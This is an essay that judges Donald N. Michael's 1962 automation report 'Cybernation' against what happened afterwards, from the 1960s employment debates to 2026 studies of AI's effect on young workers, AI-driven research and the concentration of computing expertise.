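# Donald N. Michael's 1962 automation warnings, judged from 2026

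## The 1962 report and how later writers have used it

Donald N. Michael's *Cybernation: The Silent Conquest* (1962) is a 47-page report on what automation and computers would do to American work, government and democracy over the following twenty years. Michael was a social psychologist. His publisher, the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, was a think tank in Santa Barbara, California, that belonged to a foundation, the Fund for the Republic. The Center's consultants in 1962 included the physicist Isidor Rabi, the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, the president of the University of California and a sitting Supreme Court justice, so the warning came from well inside the American establishment. The Center gave away sample copies and placed no restrictions on reprinting, which partly explains how widely the text circulated in its first few years.

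VIAF, an international library file, gives Michael's dates as 1923 to 2000. Selin and Collyns, who compiled his bibliography, list work from the 1950s on how people learn from instructional films, how ground troops would react to an atomic attack, and how civilians would behave under bombardment. In 1957 he published an article on what limits the usefulness of social scientists in military systems analysis. He cited it in the 1962 report when he wrote that many systems analysts have great difficulty with the more ambiguous and less logical sides of society. By the end of the 1950s he had turned to the social effects of space exploration and led a study of them for the Brookings Institution. Later he wrote mostly about planning, in *The Unprepared Society* (1968) and *Learning to Plan and Planning to Learn* (1973). The journal *Futures*, which published his essay *Some observations regarding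 a missing elephant* (2001) after his death, called him one of the intellectual fathers of futures studies and noted that he belonged to the Club of Rome, the group behind *The Limits to Growth*. He was not a dogmatic forecaster by the end, and in an earlier version of that essay (2000) he told readers that he had "not reached any conclusions".

Michael coined the word "cybernation" and explained in a footnote that he used it to avoid repeating "automation and computers". By automation he meant devices that sense and move, and so replace or improve on human hands and eyes. By computers he meant devices that perform logical and decision-making tasks very fast. He placed the two on a continuum, with something like an oil refinery in the middle, where a computer interprets data and uses it to run a physical process. The word comes from "cybernetics", Norbert Wiener's name for the study of communication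 and control in people and machines. That field had great prestige. Müggenburg and Pias (2017), in *Witless slaves or lively artifacts?*, describe how it came to be seen as able to answer any kind of societal question, at a time when promising to predict the future gave authority to almost any undertaking.

Michael saw "a very good possibility" that cybernation differed so much in degree from earlier machinery that it amounted to a difference in kind, because engineers no longer had to copy the worker. He wrote that someone could invent an automatic bricklayer, but that it was more likely someone would redesign buildings so that they needed no bricklaying. The electronics industry had similarly already largely replaced hand-wired circuits with printed ones. On this view, machines can displace more tasks than they can imitate.

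In his first footnote, Michael set his horizon at "the next twenty years or so", or until about 1982. He also listed five assumptions there: international relations would go on under the same general conditions; the weapons industries would continue to support a major share of the economy; there would be major discoveries in other technologies, including psychology and medicine; cities and population would keep growing as they had been; and there would be no major shift in social attitudes or in public and private goals. Mattick (1962), a Marxist critic, remarked that all of these imply that existing trends will continue.

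The fifth assumption matters more than its place at the bottom of a footnote suggests. Michael argued that no remedy could take effect until Congress and the taxpayers changed their attitudes considerably. Since he had already assumed that they would not, he had partly built the failure of the remedies into his premises. He also departed from this assumption in his closing pages, on life after the machines have taken over, where he wrote that attitudes toward work and play would "have changed greatly".

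His central employment forecast is also hard to disprove. He predicted that in twenty years, other things being equal, most of the routine blue-collar and white-collar tasks "that can be done by cybernation will be". The condition that other things be equal covers any surprise in the wider economy. Limiting the forecast to tasks that cybernation can do makes it nearly true by definition, since a defender can always say that machines could not yet do the tasks people still perform.

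The argument as a whole is firmer than that sentence. A firm that automates successfully can undercut a competitor that still pays people, so each firm automates because it expects the others to. Michael thought the same probably held between nations. Machines then take over routine work in factories, shops, offices and middle management. This causes displacement, the loss of particular jobs or tasks whether or not total employment falls. Michael feared that displacement would become technological unemployment, meaning lasting joblessness because work disappears faster than new work arrives. Government meanwhile turns to computers because nothing else can handle the data in time, and it ends up making decisions that most citizens and many officials cannot check. Schools, unions and legislatures respond late. The harm first appears in scattered places, and often it consists of people not being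 hired, which is harder to notice than people being fired. By the time anyone can trace the trouble to cybernation, the equipment is already in use, and going back may cost more than private firms can bear.

Michael's report makes many predictions, on different subjects and of different quality, so it is fairer to judge each one separately. Readers who call him wrong because of the decades of work that followed, or early because of recent AI, treat the report as a single prediction. The test for each claim is whether the outcome came about, whether it did so by the early 1980s, and whether it did so in the way Michael described. The date needs its own check because otherwise any failed forecast could be excused as "too early". The mechanism needs one because an outcome can occur for unrelated reasons. Suppose that American firms had cut their middle managers by 1982, but only because of a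 recession. Michael would have been right about the outcome and the date but wrong about computers. A claim with the wrong date and a sound mechanism deserves more attention today than that one, since its cause may still be at work.

### Reception in the 1960s

On January 29, 1962, *The New York Times* ran the report on its front page under the headline "Automation Report Sees Vast Job Loss" (Bassett and Roberts, 2019, *Automation now and then*). Most of Michael's early readers took it the same way. The left-wing magazine *Dissent* reviewed the pamphlet that year in *Cybernation: The Trauma that Awaits Us* (1962), which opens with high praise and turns immediately to employment. President Kennedy had recently objected to electrical workers winning a 25-hour week. The reviewer called his objection naive and irrelevant, because the real question would soon be whether industrial workers had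 any hours of work at all. The reviewer then asked, a little more cautiously, how many millions, in how many industries, would lose their jobs. Even this milder version went further than Michael, who gave no total.

The text then spread quickly and, for a think-tank pamphlet, widely, reaching legislators as well as intellectuals. Berkeley Enterprises (1962), which published the trade magazine *Computers and Automation*, reprinted it in March and misspelled the author's name as "Donald N. Michaels". Selin and Collyns list nine reprints and translations, whole or partial, between 1962 and 1968. They include two French versions, an Italian one, and reprints in an anthology on corporate power and a book of readings for a Senate subcommittee on employment and manpower. Erkki Huhtamo's media-history essay *From Cybernation to Interaction* (1999) cites a tenth in its footnotes, from the 1963 collection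 *Of Men and Machines*. Michael also spoke on cybernation at a Department of Labor seminar in 1964 and gave a statement to a congressional subcommittee in 1966.

People now associate the word "cybernation" with a document that Michael did not sign. In March 1964, thirty-two public figures calling themselves the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about three upheavals: cybernation, nuclear weaponry and the movement for human rights. The signatories included the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the chemist Linus Pauling and James Boggs, a Black autoworker and civil rights activist. They claimed that combining computers with self-regulating machines gave "almost unlimited productive capacity" and required less and less human labor, so jobs could no longer serve as the general way of distributing income. Boggs summarized the program as calling for large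 public works, cheap housing, public transit, redistribution of income, union representation for the unemployed and some government limits on how fast firms introduced the technology.

The committee probably took the word "cybernation" and a fear about jobs from Michael, and added its own politics. Bassett and Roberts find that its definition of cybernation largely follows his. The committee also published from Santa Barbara, the Center's home town, which suggests a connection but does not prove that it borrowed from him. Apart from the vocabulary and the diagnosis of the labor market, the two texts differ. The memorandum's signatories thought that cybernation, properly used, was "the road out of want and toward a decent life". Michael considered retraining, shorter hours, public works and even emigration, and said that nobody knew whether any of it would be adequate. He did not propose separating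 income from employment, which was the committee's boldest idea.

The memorandum also reached people who were unlikely to read a think-tank report. Civil rights workers put it on the curriculum of their schools in Mississippi, and it inspired "Riders of the Purple Wage", a science fiction story about a violent and banal society of leisure. But its fame tied the whole subject to a claim about the end of work, and the mid-1960s were a bad time to make that claim. In the *Detroit Free Press*, apparently in 1965, James Robinson mocked the forecasters who had expected ten percent unemployment that year, and presented cybernation as the latest product of the same ivory towers. Michael had not predicted an unemployment rate for any year, and his own deadline was still seventeen years away. *Dissent* complained in a *Notebook* item headed "Real News and Automated Villains" that *Look*, *Fortune*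 and *The New York Times* had all printed glowing stories about automation within a few days of one another, and its editors suspected a counterattack. Whatever the cause, the word "cybernation" soon fell out of use.

The report's influence on the sociologist Daniel Bell may have mattered more than all its reprints. Bell disputed Michael's figures on productivity in *The New York Review of Books* in 1965 and went on to write *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973), a founding text of the idea that modern economies run on theoretical knowledge. The historian Howard Brick, whom Bassett and Roberts cite, argues that Bell wrote the book more or less as a response to *The Silent Conquest*. If Brick is right, Michael did most to shape later thought by provoking Bell, whose book people still read more than Michael's report.

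### Rediscoveries since the 1990s

References to the report become scarce after the 1960s, and media historians have paid more attention to the word "cybernation" than to Michael's argument. Huhtamo cites Michael for the definition but doubts that he coined the word merely for convenience. He reads it as a strategic attempt to clear away the associations that "automation" had picked up from the assembly line. Huhtamo also lists a 1962 book by Michael called *Automation* among the interesting but forgotten works of the period. This is probably a mistake, since Selin and Collyns record no such title, and the automation book that the same publisher, Vintage, brought out that year was an anthology edited by Morris Philipson that included Michael's report.

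Bassett and Roberts give the fullest modern account. They credit Michael with coining "cybernation" and call his report "at once detailed and speculative, prescriptive and bewildered", which is fair. They argue more broadly that automation anxiety, the public fear that machines will make workers unnecessary, is cyclical. Each wave responds to new machines but revives old arguments, so those of the early 1960s come back in books about robots and in left-wing visions of a life without wages. This explains well why a text from 1962 can sound current, but it doesn't show whether a given wave of fear is justified, because the fear may be correct even if it was groundless in every earlier wave.

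One of their examples, the futurist Martin Ford, takes up that problem in *Rise of the Robots*. He asks whether the signatories of the 1964 memorandum were definitively wrong or had sounded the alarm far too soon. He gives the clearest version of the "early" verdict, arguing that computers had barely entered the workplace and that the postwar decades were mostly years of rising incomes and low unemployment.

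Bassett and Roberts are less reliable on Michael's own text. They say he argued that cybernation is necessary for a democratic system to survive. He wrote nearly the reverse, that if democracy was to survive at all, "we shall need far more understanding of the consequences of cybernation". He did think a growing population and economy needed some cybernation, but he regarded its effect on democracy as the danger. They also attribute to him and the 1964 committee a vision of plenty in which goods would be freely available to all. Michael doubted that prices would even fall in step with the paychecks of displaced workers. Both errors make his views seem closer to the committee's memorandum than they were.

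In *Donald N. Michael on our future cybernation* (2014), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen quotes the passage in which Michael foresees a "small, almost separate, society of people in rapport with the advanced computers", trained from childhood as intensively as ballerinas. That page is one of the most original in the report and has little to do with the number of jobs. Cowen's summary of what happens to everyone else is less exact. He has them working short hours at public tasks and living on "the public dole", whereas Michael expected government to employ them on work that it would deliberately protect from automation. Cowen also mentions the idea of sending surplus workers abroad, which Michael took from Herbert Striner and examined among several others.

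Current writers on AI have mostly turned to the memorandum instead. *The Cybernation Revolution*, an essay in Free Systems, a newsletter on the politics of AI, cites it (as the "Triple Threat Memorandum") as a lesson in humility, because the experts of 1964 were badly wrong about jobs, though the essay adds that this time feels different. It does not mention Michael, which is curious because the newsletter's stated concern is that AI will concentrate economic and political power, and Michael had devoted a chapter to how computers might do that. Among historians of AI criticism, his name appears in a list of several dozen early critics, with nothing about what he argued. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) covers the early warnings through Wiener and the physicist C. F. von Weizsäcker, who in 1968 asked how people could stay free from "the control of anonymous powers". A search of AI preprints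 found no paper that cites the 1962 report. The search could easily have missed a footnote, but it found no sign that writers on AI risk or governance treat Michael as a predecessor.

Later readers have therefore kept the word "cybernation" and the warning about jobs, and have mostly ignored the rest. That emphasis doesn't match the report, in which Michael gave fifteen pages to employment and eleven to decisions, public opinion and control. Those eleven pages cover opacity, the inability of citizens or even operators to see how a computer reached its result, and institutional lag, the delay between a technology's effects and an adequate response. Cowen's passage touches on opacity. The only rediscovery of the report that gives much space to its political argument is a personal blog post, Apaydin's *Quiet End of Work*, which says Michael warned of "mass irrelevance", a phrase he did not use.

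In the 1960s that side of his thinking reached readers largely through other publications. In October 1964 the *George Washington Law Review* published his article on the computer, individual freedom and the right to privacy. Selin and Collyns record that a House subcommittee reprinted it in July 1966 in its hearings on *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy*, and that French and American editors reprinted it again over the next four years. An abridged version of his 1968 essay on planning and politics appeared in a 1971 volume, *Information Technology in a Democracy*. Congress printed his work on jobs in a separate set of documents, and those are the ones later writers have remembered.

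## Jobs: what was lost, what was not, and who was never hired

Michael began with factories, where jobs had already been lost. Using figures from *Time*, he reported that employment in the car industry had fallen from 746,000 in 1955 to 614,000 in 1960, and that chemical firms were producing 27 percent more than in 1956 with 3 percent fewer production workers. Unions estimated that manufacturing had lost 1.5 million blue-collar jobs in six years. Michael expected Black workers to suffer most, because the docks, factories and mines that had given them their steadiest work were automating, and prejudice in hiring would keep them out of other jobs.

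The usual answer in 1962 was that service industries would hire these people. Michael replied that services were automating too. The Census Bureau had needed 4,100 statisticians for its tabulations in 1950 and only fifty in 1960. The Bell telephone system handled 50 percent more calls than it had ten years earlier, with 10 percent more staff. Macy's was trying out a machine that sold 36 items and gave change. He thought customers would get used to this, as they had in supermarkets, and that their indifference would make further automation easier.

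Michael's warning about middle managers relied on Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, who had predicted in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1958 that computers would take planning away from middle managers and hand it to specialists and a small top group. Michael saw few other jobs for displaced managers. Firms that had not yet computerized might hire some of the best, but they would probably have to computerize eventually to compete. The government was buying computers too, and there were few jobs in top management. Few people could move up into the professions, which required rare abilities and long training. By the time schools had produced more doctors and lawyers, computers would be doing part of their work.

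Most of this would happen without dismissals. Michael wrote that a chief effect of cybernation on employment "is not to hire rather than to fire". He may have taken the idea from a *Time* headline of February 1961, "The Automation Jobless . . . Not Fired, Just Not Hired", since he cited the article three times. Such a change harms people looking for a first job. The Labor Department expected 26 million adolescents to seek work in the 1960s, and about 30 percent of adolescents were dropping out of high school.

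Everything Michael predicted after the factory stage depended on how capable computers would become. He saw "every reason to believe" that within two decades computers outside the laboratory would do original thinking as good as that expected of most middle-level staff. His evidence was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of play, and Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, an early machine that learned to recognize shapes. In 1982 computers could keep a ledger or route a telephone call, but none could answer a letter of complaint. The forecast came true only in the 2020s, about forty years later than Michael expected. On a benchmark of economically valuable tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues published in 2025, AI systems matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time, and later systems are better.

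That error damaged the rest of his argument more than a simple delay would have. Machines took over tasks that needed only counting, switching or the control of a physical process more or less on his schedule, but not tasks that needed reading, conversation and judgment. Displaced factory workers, or more often their children, could therefore still find work in offices, hospitals, schools and shops, a possibility his argument had to rule out.

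### Employment from 1962 to 1982

Michael quoted the labor reporter A. H. Raskin's estimate that the United States would need 13.5 million more jobs in the 1960s to keep up with a growing labor force, not counting those needed to replace jobs lost to machines. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey, employment rose from about 65.8 million in 1960 to 78.7 million in 1970, a gain of 12.9 million. That was nearly enough to keep up, because the labor force grew slightly less than Raskin had expected. Unemployment fell from 5.5 percent in 1962 to 3.5 percent in 1969. Michael also cited a projection that six million more women would join the labor force by 1970 if there were jobs for them, and he worried about those who would be stuck at home and bored. About eight million more women had joined by then.

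About 99.5 million Americans were working in 1982, nearly 50% more than in 1962. Even Michael's case about factory jobs was weaker than it looked. His figures for the car industry started in a boom year and ended in a recession, and American manufacturing employment kept growing until 1979.

Unemployment averaged 9.7 percent in 1982, the highest annual rate since the Second World War. This matched the date and outcome Michael forecast, but not the cause, because the recession followed steep interest rate increases by the Federal Reserve to fight inflation. By 1989 the rate had fallen to 5.3 percent, although firms had filled their offices with computers in the meantime. His forecast about Black workers was also wrong. He thought the ratio of Black to white unemployment was getting worse, but the injustice persisted without growing, and the ratio was a little over two to one in 1962 and much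 the same in 1982.

### Tellers, managers and free time

Michael thought that a computer able to identify fingerprints and check them at once against a central credit record could eliminate every service job that consisted of identifying customers, and he gave bank tellers as his example. No such computer existed, but he correctly expected one within two decades. The FBI ran the first computer search of its fingerprint files in 1980. Banks had meanwhile chosen to identify customers by a plastic card and a secret number, and the first American cash machine had opened in 1969.

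The total number of bank tellers rose from roughly 300,000 in 1970 to well over half a million in the mid-2000s, even though each branch came to need fewer of them. The economist James Bessen found that the average city branch went from about twenty tellers to thirteen between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened over 40 percent more of them in cities. The sociologist Daniel Bell had predicted in 1965 that electronic equipment would probably not throw many bank employees out of work, because banking was still growing.

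The number of tellers has since fallen to about 350,000, as customers have moved to banking by phone and banks have closed branches. Many of those customers unlock their bank's app with a fingerprint. Michael was therefore nearly right about how teller jobs would be lost, but he was wrong about the date by some thirty years and did not foresee the long rise in teller numbers before the decline.

His forecast for middle management did not come true in the period he set. The country had about seven million managers and administrators in 1960 and nearly eleven million in 1980. Large firms did remove layers of management later in the 1980s and in the 1990s, but they were responding to takeovers and foreign competition as well as computers, so the cuts are weak evidence for his claim that computers would replace managers.

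Michael did somewhat better on leisure. He divided the coming decades' population into four groups: the unemployed, low-paid workers on short hours, well-paid workers on short hours, and professionals and executives with no more free time than before. He considered the second group the real leisure problem because its members would have free time but no money to enjoy it. The general move to a four-day week that would have created the two short-hours groups never happened. The first and last groups are easier to recognize. The economists Peter Kuhn and Fernando Lozano found that very long working weeks became more common among American men after 1980, especially among the highly educated and well paid. At the other end, Walsh (2023) reports in *More than programming?* that 22 percent of American men aged 21 to 30 without a college degree had not worked at all in the year before a 2015 count.

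This split can be explained without computers, because neither employers nor workers with jobs have a reason to share out the work. Mattick (1962), in *The Economics of Cybernation*, predicted overwork for some and unemployment for others, arguing that employers hire as few people as they profitably can, while workers with jobs want enough hours to keep up their standard of living.

### Why mass unemployment did not come

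Bell set out his explanation in "The Bogey of Automation" (The New York Review of Books, August 1965). He relied on aggregate figures because anyone can find a striking example. Output per hour had grown by about 2 percent a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3 percent since the war, and the largest gains had come in farming, as surplus workers left for the factories. In manufacturing the postwar rate was only 2.5 percent. Bell did not think these figures showed a revolution. He thought unemployment was high because the economy had grown too slowly since 1957 to absorb both rising productivity and a growing labor force. He also used a test by the economist Robert Solow. If machines were making the unskilled unemployable, the differences in unemployment between occupations and between regions should have widened during the 1950s, and they had not.

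Bell's most concrete evidence came from the federal government, then the heaviest user of computers. A survey of 1,325,000 employees in ten agencies found that computers had displaced 1,628 of them in three years, and that no more than 2 percent of those displaced had lost their jobs. But a survey of existing staff excludes the applicants an agency no longer needs, and Michael had said in 1962 that those were the people to watch. Bell partly conceded the point, writing that banks and telephone companies would now add fewer jobs than they would have without automation, and that this was how living standards rise.

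In The New York Review of Books that November, Michael replied that averages "wash out" the places where workers are already being hurt. He quoted the Secretary of Labor, Willard Wirtz, on the man with one foot on a hot stove and the other in a freezer, who is comfortable on average. He added that firms had needed ten years to learn how to fit computers into their business and that few yet used them well, so a small effect so far was weak evidence about the future. Both points are good, but Michael did not answer Solow's test, which had used figures below the level of the national average.

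Michael also objected to how Bell had read him. Bell had quoted a sentence from Michael's *The Next Generation* (1965) saying that within ten to twenty years cybernation "will disrupt the whole labor market". Michael answered that he had deliberately written "disrupt", not "unemploy", to include people who kept their jobs but whose work changed radically in content and status.

Because of this distinction, the unemployment figures don't refute the sentence, which describes fairly well what happened to typesetters and telephone operators. But the distinction also makes the claim weaker as a forecast, because Michael gave no measure of disruption, and almost any twenty years of American industrial history would count as disruptive. Nor does it help the 1962 report, where he had made the bolder and mistaken prediction that the government would probably have to support part of the population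 through public works for the indefinite future.

Mattick had anticipated part of Bell's case from the opposite political side. He agreed that workers lost jobs to automation, but thought they might be failing to find others because of slowing capital formation, meaning investment beyond what firms need to replace worn-out equipment. Sixteen million Americans had been out of work in the Depression, before automation. Renault, the French car maker, had automated intensively after the war and then employed three times as many people as before. Similar machines accompanied rising employment in a growing economy and falling employment in a stagnant one. This link between jobs and growth accounts for the 1960s better than anything in Michael's report. Mattick's forecast was still as gloomy as Michael's, because he thought capital formation was extremely unlikely to be fast enough to prevent rising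 unemployment.

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which Congress had created to study these fears, reported in February 1966. Bell and Solow were members, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation. But the members also included Walter Reuther of the car workers' union and Thomas Watson of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them.

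In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the Commission argued that unemployment falls only when output grows faster than productivity and the labor force combined, less any fall in working hours. An extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year between 1953 and 1960 would have kept unemployment from rising. Faster growth after 1960 brought the rate down from 5.6 to 4.1 percent while automation continued. Which people lost their jobs depended on technology, but total demand determined how many stayed unemployed and how hard it was for newcomers to find work. In the Commission's words, "technology eliminates jobs, not work". The Commission still didn't consider the problem solved, and recommended that government act as employer of last resort and guarantee families a minimum income.

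Michael's reply to Bell raised one more good question, which was whether the American economy could reach full employment without a war. The Commission's chairman himself expected the fighting in Vietnam to lower unemployment further. The economist Ben Seligman had made a similar point in Commentary. Of the 4.3 million nonfarm jobs added between 1957 and 1963, he wrote, government employment accounted for 46 percent and government purchasing for another 19, while full-time jobs that industry created by its own efforts made up 5 percent. The government was therefore already running something like the public works program that Michael thought taxpayers would resist, but under other names. The economy did later reach full employment without a major war, with unemployment down to 4 percent in 2000.

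Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, listed Michael among the "criers of alarm" in Dissent's *The Automation Bogy*, but he shared Michael's view of what machines would be able to do. In 1965 he had predicted that within twenty years they would be able to do any work a man could do. He was at least as wrong as Michael about the date, but he expected the economy to go on finding work for people. Because the machines did not arrive, we cannot tell from the years to 1982 which of them had reasoned better about what would happen if they did. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) makes a related point, that the Commission's maxim held for the 1960s but economists no longer agree it will continue to hold.

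### Young workers and AI

By 2025, machines of roughly the kind Michael had described were in wide use, and economists had started to look for their effects in payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. An earlier version of the paper had put the decline at 13 percent.

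In their August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up or take over, divided them into five groups, and compared the two most exposed groups with the other three. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the exposed occupations and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This measure is simpler than the earlier ones, so 13, 16 and 19 percent should not be read as a trend. On the new measure, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

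Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent. Michael's complaint about averages was justified here, because young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample and their losses hardly change the total.

The records also show that the gap opened in hiring. After 2022 young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this drop was no smaller where exposure to AI was highest than where it was lowest. Hyman and colleagues, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found signs of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers in California, but most of the evidence fits the pattern Michael described. MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026), an overview from November, says "They are not being fired — they are being hired less often," which is close to *Time*'s wording of 1961.

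Whether AI caused the change is less certain. The losses are largest where people use AI to do a task for them, and employment is flat or rising where they use it to help with one, as one would expect if AI were responsible. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the three economists' summary of the revision, adds that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. But some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The difference for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 percentage points. It halves after controlling for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees, and is no longer statistically significant after also controlling for interest rates and remote work. Something other than AI may have reduced employment in graduate occupations, or AI may be best at what colleges teach.

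Several other studies find little or no effect of AI on jobs. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They ruled out average effects of more than a percent or two, but their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when many workplaces had only begun to use chatbots. Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, working at Yale's Budget Lab, found that the mix of occupations in the American economy stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, as they describe in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The mix was changing a little faster than in the past, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025), but the change had begun before AI was widely used.

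The newest of these studies is the hardest to dismiss because it deals directly with beginners. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's household survey for June, July and August 2026. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they counted people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job.

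This conflicts less with the payroll study than it seems. A graduate who cannot find programming work and takes a warehouse job is missing from the exposed occupation but is not unemployed. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss, and total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 percent, so "disrupt" describes the situation better than "unemploy."

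Surveys that ask workers whether they have lost a job to AI miss almost all the jobs that employers decided not to advertise, because workers rarely know about them. This also makes it hard to base policy on such losses. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon asked 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, and about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI. Three times as many said that AI had helped them win a promotion or similar advancement.

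Michael feared most for teenagers without training and for managers in mid-career. In the American payroll data, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent, and the shortfall is among people in their early twenties, many of them with degrees. So far employers seem to have kept their middle managers and hired fewer beginners, whereas Michael assumed that a machine able to think as well as a middle manager would take the manager's job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, while it makes knowledge gained through practice more valuable.

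## Concentrated expertise and decisions nobody can check

Michael expected cybernation to take political influence, as well as work, away from most people. He thought that only a small group would have the skill to deal with advanced computers, and that government would know things nobody else could, because only it could pay for the surveys and the machines. He also thought that citizens would be unable to judge decisions made with computers, because officials would keep the information secret and most people would not understand it anyway. These claims need separate tests, since a skill can be rare while information is public, and a decision can be impossible to check even when everyone owns the same machine.

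### The society of experts

The "small, almost separate, society" that Cowen rediscovered in 2014 consists of people whose relationship with their machines "cannot be shared with the average man". Michael thought the barrier was talent and early training. Yet in his introduction he wrote that non-specialists could run smaller computers after a few hours' training by plugging in tapes of ready-made instructions. Libraries of such tapes could supply everything from a square root to the design of a bridge, and he thought small firms might buy what they needed from service companies. In these side remarks he anticipated packaged software and cloud computing, and they have aged better than his emphasis on talent and early training.

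The barrier has mostly gone for people who only want to use AI. More than a billion people use it by writing or speaking in ordinary language. Some get much more out of it than others, but nobody needs to start learning in childhood.

Few companies can build a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest ones available to the public. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters to themselves, held the top four places in a widely used ranking on September 1. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, held the next four. Most other builders can't afford to compete. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4, which is now several generations old, had cost more than $100 million to train. Experts are scarce too, and in 2025 Meta reportedly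 offered a few of them pay packages worth more than $100 million.

The lead these firms hold is short. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before a given date a publicly available closed model had first matched each leading open-weight model's benchmark score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, found a gap of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If anyone can download a model as capable as the experts' half a year later, the experts are not very separate from everyone else.

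Raschka notes, however, that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. People also cannot learn how to make the next model just by downloading one. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data.

Companies have also begun to decide who may use which abilities. In September OpenAI announced that it would release its Astra model broadly but at first keep its strongest cybersecurity capabilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). However talented or well trained outsiders are, they still need the company's permission, a barrier Michael did not consider.

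Michael made a related forecast about research. He thought much of what passed for creative science was routine work by mediocre people. Sooner or later, he expected, "one general of science or engineering" would get further with more push-buttons than with more "intellectual foot-soldiers".

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is the most striking test so far. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, presents a proof by an internal AI system that such a flow can break down. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the effort at about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that comes to 880,000 agent-hours,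 or about what 440 people would work in a year. The agents did the work of the foot-soldiers Michael had imagined machines replacing.

It is less clear who the general was. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) noted that the result was controversial. Live Science reported that month that, according to the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Its proof lets a smooth outside force act on the fluid. Terence Tao recounted on his blog that Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof in November that needs no such force. Two people using powerful machines to solve a problem of that size is close to what Michael described.

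Michael's claim, though, was about how many ordinary scientists would still be needed, and mathematics is a poor test of it. Mathematicians have always worked alone or in small groups, so there was no large workforce to cut. Testing the claim would require evidence from laboratory science, where many people run experiments under one senior researcher.

### Who holds the privileged information

In 1962 the federal government was using 524 computers and was the main customer for more. Michael argued that only government had the facilities for surveys on a massive scale, and that the machines were worth their cost only to an organization that had to make the kinds of decisions a government makes. He wrote that access to information "at the time it is needed" was enough to gain and keep power.

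Michael doubted that much of the government, let alone the public, could have access to the kind of data and forecasts that computers produced. This forecast was already failing within the twenty years it covered, because computing became cheap and more institutions wanted it. From 1969 a private company, Data Resources Inc., sold economic data and forecasts from its own model of the economy to businesses and government agencies. Congress created its own budget office in 1974, largely so that it would not have to rely on the president's figures.

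He was closer to right about national security. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing a cipher for federal use discovered a powerful way to attack such ciphers. After talking to the National Security Agency (NSA), which by most accounts already knew of the method, IBM kept it secret. Academic cryptographers published the method around 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith described the company's earlier discovery and secrecy in 1994.

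Something similar happened in 2026, with the companies in a stronger position. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

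Michael assumed that government would own the best machines and therefore know first, and that businesses and citizens would depend on what it chose to release. In this case, private companies owned the machines and the government depended on them to disclose what they found. The NSA may have found the same weaknesses earlier and said nothing, as with IBM's cipher. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), but an intelligence service that already knew would be unlikely to announce it.

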